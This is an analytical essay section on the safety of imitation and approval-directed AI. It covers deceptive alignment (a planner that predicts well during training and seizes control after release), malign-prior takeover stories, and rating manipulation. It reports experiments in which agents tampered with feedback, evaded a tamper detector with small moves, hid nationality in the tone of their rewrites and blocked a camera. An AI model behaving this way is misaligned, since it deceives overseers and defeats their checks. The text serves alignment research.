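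When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of what people would do with that much power. A defender of the paper answered that a person with 10 million dollars has little desire to take risks to reach 10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. The critic expected at least 10 per cent of people to take the 10 trillion without others' consent if they could keep it. He agreed that imitators were probably safe, but only because he expected them to be weak. Another commenter pointed out that some people do want mass death, so it matters whom the machine copies.

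The point about power is important for a plan like Christiano's. One copy of Hugh working at Hugh's speed can't conquer the world even if he wants to, but a million fast copies working together might. The outcome would then depend heavily on what Hugh would do with an ability he has never had, and his past behaviour is poor evidence about that. It is still reasonable to think he wouldn't want everyone dead, so the objection makes tyranny more plausible than extinction.

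Cohen and Hutter also assume that the machine will keep imitating well. Training rewards a good match with what people did in the past. A network could predict Hugh correctly in all ten billion training examples and still do something else the first time it controls a bank account. Observers could tell it from Hugh once it acted, but by then it might be too late. The short argument can't rule out such a network. Doing so requires asking how training might produce one.

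### The goal of predicting well

People sometimes suggested to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would be safe if it only answered questions, because then it wouldn't need any goals. He replied in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that such a machine "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It would have to choose ways of solving problems, gather information and improve its own code. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators:

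1. To imitate a person, a machine predicts what that person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately.
4. Most goals are easiest to reach with complete control over humanity and all available resources.
5. The part of the machine that directs its attention will recognise this and take control.

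For example, to predict whether Hugh will close the factory, this part of the machine might choose between studying the inspection report and studying his past decisions. It could study both in more depth if it had a thousand more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them.

Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. Predicting Hugh's next action is a short-term goal, and seizing power mostly helps with long-term ones. Their main reply is that the attention-directing part would have no evidence that its choices affect the outside world before the prediction comes out. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do, and a simple one fits all its experience: a choice changes the rest of the calculation, which produces a more or less accurate prediction. Planning a takeover would require a more complicated model that includes outside effects it has never observed. A computer might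 in principle leak signals through its hardware, but this part of the program would have no reason to look for the first leak.

Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a program must know a great deal about Earth to predict people, including facts about the computer it runs on, that knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. To compare options, the program must also predict what would happen if it chose differently, which requires extra rules connecting each possible choice to the state of a particular machine.

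Their reply makes this kind of takeover look unlikely, although nobody has measured how much more complicated the second picture is. A model that has read thousands of articles about AI and computer hardware already has many of the pieces. But Yudkowsky was describing a machine that gathers its own information and rewrites its own code. An imitator that learns from a fixed set of records does neither, so his argument applies less well to it.

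### Beings inside the predictor

Christiano's argument concerns an ideal predictor like the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem on reward-seeking agents, which considers every program that fits the data. It gives a program of *L* bits a weight of about 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight. Some short programs simulate an entire universe, and intelligent beings may evolve there. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the argument goes as follows:

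1. To imitate a person, a machine predicts what that person would do.
2. Good prediction in a complicated world means taking many complicated explanations seriously.
3. The predictor favours explanations that fit its past observations.
4. In some of these explanations, intelligent beings in another universe broadcast the observations on purpose, in case somebody is simulating them to make predictions.
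5. The beings choose at random what to broadcast, and might happen to match this predictor's data.
6. They have a motive, because broadcasting is cheap and a record of accurate predictions would let them slip in a well-timed "mistake" that leads people to build an AI serving the beings.
7. Beings who promote their own interests are a simple idea, so the predictor gives this explanation serious weight.
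8. It therefore repeats the mistake, and the beings gain control.

Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers this possibly correct, rather than likely, for the AI that people will actually build.

The beings could win because an honest explanation is long. It has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out Hugh's records from everything else in the universe. In an invented example, describing the physics might take 200 bits and picking out the records 300, for a total of 500. The beings would ignore dust clouds and the insides of stars, and broadcast only data that somebody might use for an important decision. Their program might need 200 bits for the physics of their universe, 20 for their decision to broadcast, and 100 to pick Hugh's records out of the important data. That makes 320 bits, so their program would have 2^180 times the weight of the honest one.

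Cohen and Hutter answer that a program can leave out the beings and describe important data directly. It would still need the 100 bits to pick out Hugh's records, but a definition of "important" would replace the other 220, and they think it would be shorter. If it weren't, they argue, people ought to believe that such beings are behind their own experiences too. Christiano's argument works only if the definition is longer, so that the shortest way to specify what is important is to describe a small universe whose inhabitants work it out for themselves.

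Christiano told the story more vividly in 2021, in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilization discovers that its physics is a very simple program, and devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to influencing anyone who might be running it. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of trying this, that adds about 7 bits to the explanation. Cohen objected that the civilization could only guess how anyone outside reads data from its universe. Christiano replied that it could write to many likely places at once and ignore any it couldn't control.

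One researcher who had long doubted the argument decided, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, that it had no obvious logical flaw. But it works only if the beings' universe is simple, produces intelligent life fairly quickly and supplies enormous computing power, and if the beings care very much about influencing other universes. The researcher guessed that the ideal predictor probably isn't dangerous in practice.

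*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* gives a more practical reason for doubt. Anyone who builds a predictor to use it will favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe, including galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, is extremely slow. A commenter replied that practical predictors are not perfectly efficient either, so they might still find a program that reasons better than they do. That is possible, but it is a different worry from Christiano's. Today's language models do a limited amount of calculation for each word, far too little to simulate the history of another universe.

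### Planning without human limits

Krueger described a more ordinary route in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019):

1. If a flexible model favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions, it should come close to the process behind them, which includes planning.
2. It won't learn that process exactly.
3. It may therefore plan towards aims that humans don't share, and such a planner is likely to be dangerous because it will want things like power and resources as means to its ends.

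For example, a person may plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model may learn the planning but not the limit. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered. He noted that small errors might be harmless and that designers could choose models that are unable to plan.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a stronger version of the objection, in which "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". A model might learn the simpler idea from some of its examples and apply it in similar situations, where doing as well as possible means taking over the world first. They reply that no human has ever planned like that in any situation, so the data are strong evidence against such a model. Suppose Hugh has a report due on Friday and goes home at six every evening. A model that treats him as a planner who would do anything to guarantee a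 good report might give a 1 per cent probability to his going home. After five evenings, its odds against a model that puts that probability near 100 per cent have fallen by a factor of about ten billion. Cohen and Hutter also think a model that treats people as people in most situations and as perfect planners in a few would be oddly cumbersome.

This reply rules out a planner that is always ruthless, but Krueger's own example is harder to answer. If Hugh has never had the chance to make more than £100,000, his records can't show whether he would lose interest at ten million. A model in which he always wants more money fits those records as well as one in which he eventually has enough, and it is simpler. Records of richer people would help, but there are no records of anyone with the options a very powerful AI would have.

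One commenter told Krueger that Christiano by then wanted to copy only a small part of human behaviour, which a machine might learn exactly. An overseer would also look inside each new model during training and steer it away from anything harmful. But the commenter accepted that similar problems could return in later rounds of distillation, when the model has to copy a whole system of agents. Krueger said his concern applied to copying any process that plans over a long period, not just humans. He thought the usual intuition that such training is safe might give people false confidence.

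Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that if a machine can simulate a human working out how to reach a goal, then some part of the machine can do that reasoning itself, and that part may conclude that controlling people is the best way to reach its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A routine might list the emails that would get a computer factory built, but the factory won't be built unless something sends them. Since 2023, developers have connected many models to email accounts and other tools, so a plan that a model writes may well be carried out. Even so, a model that is still imitating Hugh will write the sort of plan Hugh would have made.

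### Behaving well until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues described the most direct version of the worry in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. Developers train a neural network by showing it a situation, comparing its prediction with what really happened, and adjusting its weights slightly to make the real outcome more probable. Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitation:

1. Developers train a neural network to predict what a person would do.
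2. One network that would succeed simulates the person and reports the result.
3. Another contains a planner with an aim of its own. It believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it if it predicts badly, and that its outputs after release will affect the world.
4. During training, the planner makes sure the network predicts the person well, so that training leaves its aim alone.
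5. After release, it uses its outputs to take control.
6. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so training may produce the one with the planner.

Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen. Cohen and Hutter point out that the group's examples involved reinforcement learning, and they object to people treating such examples as evidence about imitators.

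Their first reply is that training wouldn't lead the planner to form the beliefs in step 3. The planner's job within the network ends when the prediction comes out. Training favours whatever makes that prediction accurate, and a belief that the planner will still exist after the next adjustment doesn't make it more accurate. The planner also doesn't need to identify any part of the world as "itself". As with Yudkowsky's attention-directing part, this argument is more convincing for a system with narrow experience than for one trained on detailed descriptions of how companies train and release AI.

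The second reply is more specific to imitation. Some part of the deceptive network must work out what the person would do. During training, the planner only has to approve that part's answer, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do. The planner's weights would be more useful if they helped to identify exceptions or other things the person might plausibly do, so training should gradually repurpose them. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network that learns to recognise both pictures and recordings. If developers stop training it on recordings, it will slowly lose that skill as its weights specialise in pictures.

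How quickly this happens depends on the network. Suppose the planner gives its approval through a gate, a number *g* between 0 and 1 that multiplies the imitator's answer. With the most common kind of gate, the size of each adjustment is proportional to *g*(1 − *g*). That is 0.25 when *g* is 0.5 but only about 0.000001 when *g* is 0.999999, so training would alter the planner about 250,000 times more slowly at the higher value. However, many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step unless the data counteract this, which would gradually remove a planner that contributed nothing. If the planner and the imitator share weights, both effects are harder to calculate. Cohen and Hutter say that their reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

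Hubinger also saw prediction as a relatively favourable case. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), he and other colleagues wrote that predictive models present the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of (getting a model to pursue the objective it was trained on), because the objective of prediction is so simple. This makes a deceptive imitator less likely than a deceptive reward-seeker, but it doesn't give developers a way to recognise one.

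### Seven million days of thinking

In an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano had outlined a way to catch dishonest predictors. Developers would train a million different predictors, hoping that at least one would aim only to predict faithfully. Whenever the predictors disagreed enough, the developers would pause, find out what a real human did, and discard the predictors that had been wrong. Even if a predictor behaved well for years, the method would catch it when it changed, because the honest one would disagree.

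Yudkowsky worked out in 2018 how many tests this might take. He imagined a huge group of simulated people who send each other a quadrillion messages, and supposed that an enemy could corrupt the whole system by altering a billion of them. A dishonest predictor then needs to shift only one millionth of its probability to harmful messages. Everything a real human might write becomes one millionth less likely under this predictor than under an honest one. After *n* tests, its odds relative to the honest predictor have fallen by a factor of

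(1 − 0.000001)^*n* ≈ e^(−*n*/1,000,000)

A million tests therefore cut the odds only by a factor of e, about 2.7. To reach 1,000 to 1, the developers need about 6.9 million tests, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Each test requires a day of human thought, so the total is about 19,000 years. Ten thousand people working every day could finish in about two years. If only a hundred people were trustworthy enough, which Yudkowsky considered a lot to ask, they would need about 190 years.

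A large group of dishonest predictors could make the job harder by gambling. Suppose ten of the human's choices are as unpredictable as coin flips, so there are 1,024 possible sequences of results. If each of the million predictors bets everything on one sequence, with the bets spread evenly, about a thousand of them will get all ten right. Each of these gains a factor of 1,024 over an honest predictor that gave both results equal probability. Cancelling this advantage takes another seven million tests, for a total of 14 million. Yudkowsky suspected, but wasn't sure, that the developers would need that many for every bad predictor they wanted to remove.

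Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of tests per bad predictor would be enough. He called this a tricky mathematical problem but not a very frightening one. Choosing tests carefully could help if a predictor gives a harmful answer a probability of 99 per cent on one particular question, because it disagrees sharply with the honest predictor there. One test on that question cuts its odds by a factor of about 100, and a second such test brings the total to about 10,000. But the predictor in Yudkowsky's example is only slightly dishonest on each question, so no single question exposes it.

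Yudkowsky further objected that to find where the predictors disagree, developers would have to compare the probabilities they give to every possible message, and there are far too many messages for any real computer. He also saw no obvious way to make the method work with imperfect imitators, whose ordinary mistakes would look like disagreement. Christiano thought mathematicians could probably overcome this second difficulty too.

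By then, however, Christiano had become quite pessimistic about large collections of predictors, even ones that a single program represents implicitly to save computing power, partly because a million predictors wouldn't be enough. He had more hope for verifying a model's behaviour mathematically and for seeing inside it. Yudkowsky's arithmetic is therefore a strong objection to a method Christiano no longer relied on. It also shows why he needed something better than testing, since a predictor that is dishonest once in a million answers can pass a very large number of random checks.

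### Where does a language model's planning come from?

A model may be able to plan because it imitates people who plan, or it may contain a planner that imitates people because this serves some other aim. Christiano drew this distinction in a later exchange with critics, and thought that real systems probably did both to some extent. He thought the language models of the time planned mostly because they imitated planners. His evidence was that users got useful planning more easily by having a model imitate a person solving a problem than by giving it text that it could predict only by solving the problem itself.

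He treated each stronger model that worked this way as weak evidence that hidden planners would arrive later than his critics expected. He thought the important question was whether dangerous inner optimizers would appear before or after superhuman performance. One commenter believed superhuman performance would require such an optimizer. The reply was that an imitation of a person could already be superhuman if it ran fast enough, or if the person had AI help.

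Another participant gave a theoretical reason to expect hidden planners eventually. An exact description of a human brain is very long, but brains are not random. A program that modeled the wider world, including how evolution shaped people, could infer many of a brain's properties without storing them all. The participant argued that reasoning this good can't be completely separated from having goals, so training might come to favor an agent that reasons about people over a plain copy of a person. The participant couldn't name a task that would mark the change and did not think language models had reached that point yet.

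Yudkowsky's claim in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text is harder than being a person supports the same conclusion, because a model may not do the harder job by thinking like a person. A third commenter doubted that the distinction helped at all, since a system that imitates an optimizer is still an optimizer. That is true, but where the planning comes from affects its goals. A model that plans because Hugh plans will tend to pursue Hugh's goals, at least in situations like those it learned from.

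Reinforcement learning has since made this harder to test. A modern reasoning model may plan because planning earned reward during its later training, rather than because people plan or because a hidden planner is imitating them for its own ends. Evidence about imitators therefore has to come from base models, which have learned only to predict text.

### Models trained only to predict

A base model can misbehave without any hidden planner. Branwen's 2022 argument is a story in which, as Cohen and Hutter summarise it, a text predictor infers that its recent words belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, predicts that such an AI would take over the world, and continues accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless somebody deliberately starts such a story, and that no human author can write a takeover plan that would work, so an imitation of one couldn't either.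 Their reply is convincing about extinction, and Branwen himself considered the scenario only plausible enough to discuss. But a novelist can write a threatening email or a command that deletes files, and a model connected to a computer could send the email or run the command.

Cohen and Hutter also assume that humans wrote the training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model may instead predict the output of other AI systems without its users realising, and that some of those systems may be malign. The risk grows as AI writes more of the text on the web. An accurate imitation of a malign AI could be dangerous even if the model producing it had no aims of its own.

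*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves. The researchers added artificial documents depicting either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, and measured how often the resulting models behaved in a misaligned way. Documents about well-behaved AI made base models less misaligned, and documents about badly behaved AI made them more so. The effect was largest when the documents came late in training. Two of the comparisons used the same 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), added either during the last 9 per cent of base-model training or in an extra stage that made up the final 1 per cent.

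The researchers then trained the models further to make them into assistants, after which the timing of the documents about good AI had a less clear effect. Models trained on these documents throughout had the lowest misalignment rate, 13.2 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for those trained on them only in the final stage. The extra documents also lowered the assistants' average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with models trained on the unfiltered text alone.

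These results fit Branwen's account better than Hubinger's. If a model's behaviour depends on how its training text portrays AI, the simplest explanation is that the model imitates the AI characters in that text. A planner with a fixed aim of its own would have less reason to behave differently after training on different text. But a deceptive planner would also behave well whenever it thought it was being tested, so a low misalignment rate is weak evidence against one.

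Further training also makes models worse imitators. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how much probability base models and their further-trained versions gave to what people actually did. The base model did better in almost every comparison. The average difference, in standardised units where 0.2 usually counts as small, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also handle images. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B predicted people best, with an average log loss of 1.557, which in nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 21 per cent for the person's actual response.

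The differences are small, and they concern how closely models resemble people, not whether the models are safe. But across successive generations of Qwen, the base models became better at matching people while the gap between them and their instruction-trained versions grew. Cohen and Hutter's case for safety depends on a close match with people, so it applies better to base models than to the further-trained systems that most people use. They similarly think regulators can safely treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible.

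## Is a machine safe if it chooses whatever action a human would approve of most?

Arthur, the approval-directed agent, searches for the action it expects Hugh to rate highest. Even if no part of Arthur has aims of its own, that search could find a harmful action, either because Hugh would mistakenly rate it highly or because Arthur wrongly predicts that he would.

### How wide is the crater?

Christiano claimed that even a crude understanding of people would keep Arthur away from the worst actions, and his image of a huge crater of good-enough behaviour depended on this. In *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, he borrowed an example from Yudkowsky in which a machine considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. The machine needs to understand very little about people to predict that the user would rate this badly. Likewise, a machine told to switch off will do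 so if it expects the user to rate that higher, even if it believes it would be more useful running.

He also argued that people can judge actions more easily than outcomes. To rate a whole future, Hugh might have to evaluate billions of years of history. But if Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh can rate the choice well without knowing where the diamond is, provided he has the evidence Arthur has and thinks about it for at least as long.

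In the comments on *Act-based agents* on Arbital, Christiano reported Yudkowsky's objection that a predictor might learn too general a rule. It might infer that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, and then fill in the details of "utility" incorrectly. Suppose Hugh has rated thousands of decisions in a hospital, giving higher ratings when patients suffered less. The rule "less expected pain is better" fits all his ratings, but it also predicts that he would give a top rating to painlessly killing every patient.

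Christiano replied that this would be a bad prediction of Hugh, and that a human would find it comically bad. He thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to detect that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He conceded that this might look easy to us only because we are humans predicting humans, but he thought a machine could easily predict that people generally won't endorse actions that lead to their deaths.

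He was probably right about killing. The hospital rule is plausible only if Hugh's ratings are all the evidence the predictor has, and a model trained on ordinary human writing also has examples of people objecting to killing in many situations. But this protects Hugh only from harms that people recognise when they see them. If Arthur drafts a contract with a damaging clause on page 60, even an excellent model of Hugh may predict a high rating, because Hugh would miss the clause.

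### Searching for the top rating

In reply to the crater argument, Ryan Carey argued that Arthur searches for the highest-scoring action rather than drawing from the range of things people typically do. This brings back edge instantiation, the tendency of a strong search to find strange, extreme options that score well but are bad.

Suppose Hugh might plausibly take any of a million actions, and Arthur predicts his rating correctly for all but ten. Those ten are harmful, but Arthur predicts a rating of 0.99 for each, while the best of the others gets 0.95. If it picked at random, Arthur would take one of the ten once in 100,000 tries on average, but searching for the highest predicted rating makes it take one every time, even with the same predictions.

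Carey mentioned quantilizing, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, as a way to avoid this. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-rated portion of the actions a person might take. If Arthur picks from the top 1 per cent, ten of its 10,000 options are harmful, so the risk is one in 1,000. In general, picking from the top fraction *q* makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was to begin with. That guarantee covers each decision, but the risk adds up, and after a thousand such decisions Arthur has a 63 per cent chance of having done something harmful. Quantilizing also gives up any action better than the best that Hugh might plausibly have thought of.

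Christiano gave a partial answer in *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh will say. This would catch the ten harmful actions in the example, because the real Hugh would rate them low, but not the contract, which fools Hugh as well as Arthur's model of him.

Some critics doubted that approval-direction was a different kind of design. IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, quotes one who wrote that approval-maximization "is still taking the action that argmaxes some score", meaning the action that scores highest. A defender argued elsewhere that Arthur only does what a predictor recommends at each step, whereas training has shaped a reward-seeker's whole behaviour around earning reward. The defender argued that such training reliably produces plans to gain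 power and that these plans rarely arise any other way, so a faulty predictor would make Arthur less useful but not hostile.

The defender's distinction is reassuring when Arthur chooses between a few small actions, such as legal chess moves, but less so when a single "action" can be a 10,000-line program, because the program can contain a whole plan. Christiano claims that Arthur searches over single actions rather than sequences, but IssaRice similarly notes that this seems to depend on what counts as one action. Many developers also use ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is the kind of shaping the defender wanted to avoid.

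### Earning a rating and changing it

Arthur might also get a high rating by influencing Hugh. Christiano wrote that the version of Arthur that learns from rated examples would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements, unlike AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable description of its surroundings and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time.

One reader didn't see why, because Arthur looked to him like a version of AIXI that cared only about its next reward. Such an agent could learn that it would get a perfect score by seizing the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings and typing one in. Christiano answered that a one-step AIXI is much less frightening than the full version, because it will try to take over only if it can succeed within a single step. The reader replied that a single step might be long enough, since one action might cut the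 terminal's connection immediately and then take as long as it needed to gain control before the next rating arrived.

Christiano then explained what he saw as the real difference. An action can affect its rating in two ways. Arthur can choose a different action, which has a different rating, or it can do something that changes how Hugh rates everything. Suppose that action X puts Hugh in a better mood and raises all his ratings by 0.2, but that he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X:

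| | If Arthur does Y | If Arthur does X |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh's rating of Y | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hugh's rating of X | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A one-step AIXI does X because it would receive a rating of 0.8 for X and 0.7 for Y. Arthur instead compares how Hugh would rate the two actions in the same mood. Hugh rates Y higher in either mood, so Arthur does Y. Arthur can make this comparison because Hugh also rates actions that Arthur didn't take, which gives Arthur evidence about both X and Y.

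The reader suggested a harder case, in which Arthur knows of an argument that would give Hugh an alien set of values if he read it. Say that Hugh would rate showing him the argument at 0.1 and doing nothing at 0.9, but that after reading it he would give them 1 and 0.1. The one-step AIXI compares 0.9 with 1 and shows him the argument. Arthur's choice depends on what it expects itself to do. If *h* is the probability that Hugh reads the argument, then

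expected rating of doing nothing = 0.9(1 − *h*) + 0.1*h*

expected rating of showing the argument = 0.1(1 − *h*) + 1*h*

Showing the argument becomes the better option for Arthur once *h* is above about 47 per cent. If Arthur expects to behave well, it will, and if it expects to manipulate Hugh, it will do that. Christiano conceded that such beliefs could be self-fulfilling and that it was hard to know which way a real system would go. An outsider who wanted to replace Hugh could also exploit this by promising high ratings for actions that helped to replace him.

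He relied more on two other protections. Hugh could rate each action as he would if it had never happened, so that only the unmanipulated Hugh's ratings count, 0.9 against 0.1. Designers could also make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control. The first protection works only if the person entering the ratings is unmanipulated. If Hugh rates proposals in advance, Arthur can't manipulate him by carrying them out, but Hugh still has to look at them. Christiano acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that a system trained on such ratings would produce actions that distort a person's judgement just by being seen. He noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

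### Take one action, ask about another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned Christiano's distinction into a training method. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, gets a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 0.8 and a tampering action deserves 0.2, but tampering adds 5 to the next rating the agent sees. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, it sees 0.8 for honesty and 5.2 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it tampers a tenth of the time, the average bonus is 0.5 whichever action it asks about. Honesty then averages 1.3 and tampering 0.7. Uesato and colleagues proved that if tampering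 adds the same amount to every rating, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The feedback is also part of this world. The distance between two blocks represents the rating, and the agent can push the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the displayed rating was ever wrong by more than 10.

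| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupling brought tampering down to that level, but most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single actions. The agent trained on approval of its latest action threw a block when it passed one, but it didn't go looking for blocks. Decoupling did not always remove the whole effect: with a different learning algorithm, it reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

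The detector raised the alarm in 98 per cent of episodes when tested on a tampering agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the alarm in 46 per cent of episodes.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the manipulative argument in the earlier example. The guarantee assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, but showing the argument raises the rating for showing it and lowers the rating for doing nothing. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. In the experiment, the overseer was a program that had learned from the true rewards, so it had far more information about the game than a person usually has about a real job.

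### MONA

Google DeepMind researchers later applied the same idea to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state *s* to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected future rewards

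MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. If a plan's first move helps only because of a trick ten moves later, and the overseer doesn't see why the move is useful, the agent gets no credit for it.

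MONA addresses what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. They compared MONA with the ordinary method on three tasks, giving both the same feedback on each step. Only the ordinary method passed rewards from later steps back to earlier ones.

In the first task, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. It received high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards but wrote better programs.

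The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then made its decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model hardly ever mentioned nationality, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without using it. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and identical finances more negatively when the applicant was English. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without knowing nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

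The third task was a small grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA also kept the agent from cheating when the overseer's foresight was imperfect, but made it somewhat less capable. In the grid world, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. As the errors grew, the agent itself had to plan more steps ahead to do the job well, though there was still a planning distance at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera.

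We can learn little from these tasks about what would be lost by using MONA where long-term planning leads to something good. The researchers built all three so that a long-sighted agent's extra reward came from cheating, and MONA was meant to remove that reward. Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol as an example of a real loss. Top players thought it was a blunder until the game was over, so a human overseer would not have approved it in advance. MONA would make it difficult, if not impossible, for a program to learn such a move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those.

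The overseer also has to judge plans without seeing how they turn out. In one version of the loan task, the researchers rated each rewritten application by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because that led the copy to the right decision. Christiano had suggested letting the imagined Hugh judge with hindsight, and this experiment shows how doing so can bring back the behaviour that approval was meant to prevent.

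Expert forecasts could cause the same problem less obviously. If an overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden clue and bet that the agent would do well. The overseer would then reward the clue without knowing it was there.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An agent could also flatter its overseer or mislead them about a plan's benefits. Designers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, much as Christiano proposed. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may severely restrict a strongly superhuman system.

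Shah and Farquhar (2026), from the same team, write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that approval keeps MONA competitive because the agent still has an incentive to carry out long plans whose benefits the overseer can recognise and forecast. An overseer can do this for many plans, but could not have done it for Move 37.

### Approving the thoughts as well

Christiano wanted Arthur's internal steps to be approval-directed too, so that Arthur wouldn't look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings. Suppose Arthur is playing chess and could spend a moment looking for a bad move that Hugh would mistake for a good one. This search would be useful if Arthur chose its thoughts for their effect on the final rating. But if Arthur chooses each thought by how Hugh would rate that thought, it never starts the search, because Hugh wouldn't approve.

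*Abstract approval-direction* states both options more formally. The machine could make every internal decision in pursuit of a high V(*a*), Hugh's considered opinion of the final action *a*, or it could judge each internal decision *i* by a separate measure, V*ᵢ*. Christiano preferred the second option where feasible, but he didn't think the first was really a problem, because he saw few ways for a flawed method of pursuing a goal to do irreversible damage in the time it takes to choose one action. The chess example suggests he was too relaxed, since a search that aims only at a high V(*a*) will favour Hugh's mistakes whenever V is an estimate learned from his real ratings.

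The second option leads to an obvious regress. To decide whether Hugh would approve of a thought, Arthur has to think, and Hugh would have to approve of that thinking as well. Christiano accepted that approval stops making sense at the lowest level. Any program, including one that pursues a goal, moves a number from one part of memory to another because that is the next instruction. The important question is why the instruction is there. A programmer can choose simple rules because they tend to produce approved behaviour, and the machine can then follow them without asking whether Hugh would approve of each one.

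In an example from his own work, he had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. The rule worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he would have chosen, trained a model on the labels, and had it refer uncertain cases to him.

This answers the regress in principle, but it is less convincing for neural networks, whose low-level rules nobody writes or labels. The rules come from training, which usually measures only results. In the approval post, Christiano discussed a similar case, a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour. He thought this would give designers very crude control, and that an agent selected for maximising Hugh's reported approval in tests need not do so elsewhere, just as people don't reliably maximise their number of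 descendants. He thought it unlikely but possible that anyone would build AI this way. Modern training differs from such a search because it calculates how to adjust each weight, but Hugh still can't rate the billions of small calculations inside a model.

He can rate the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, and Google has published evidence of what may happen when he does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

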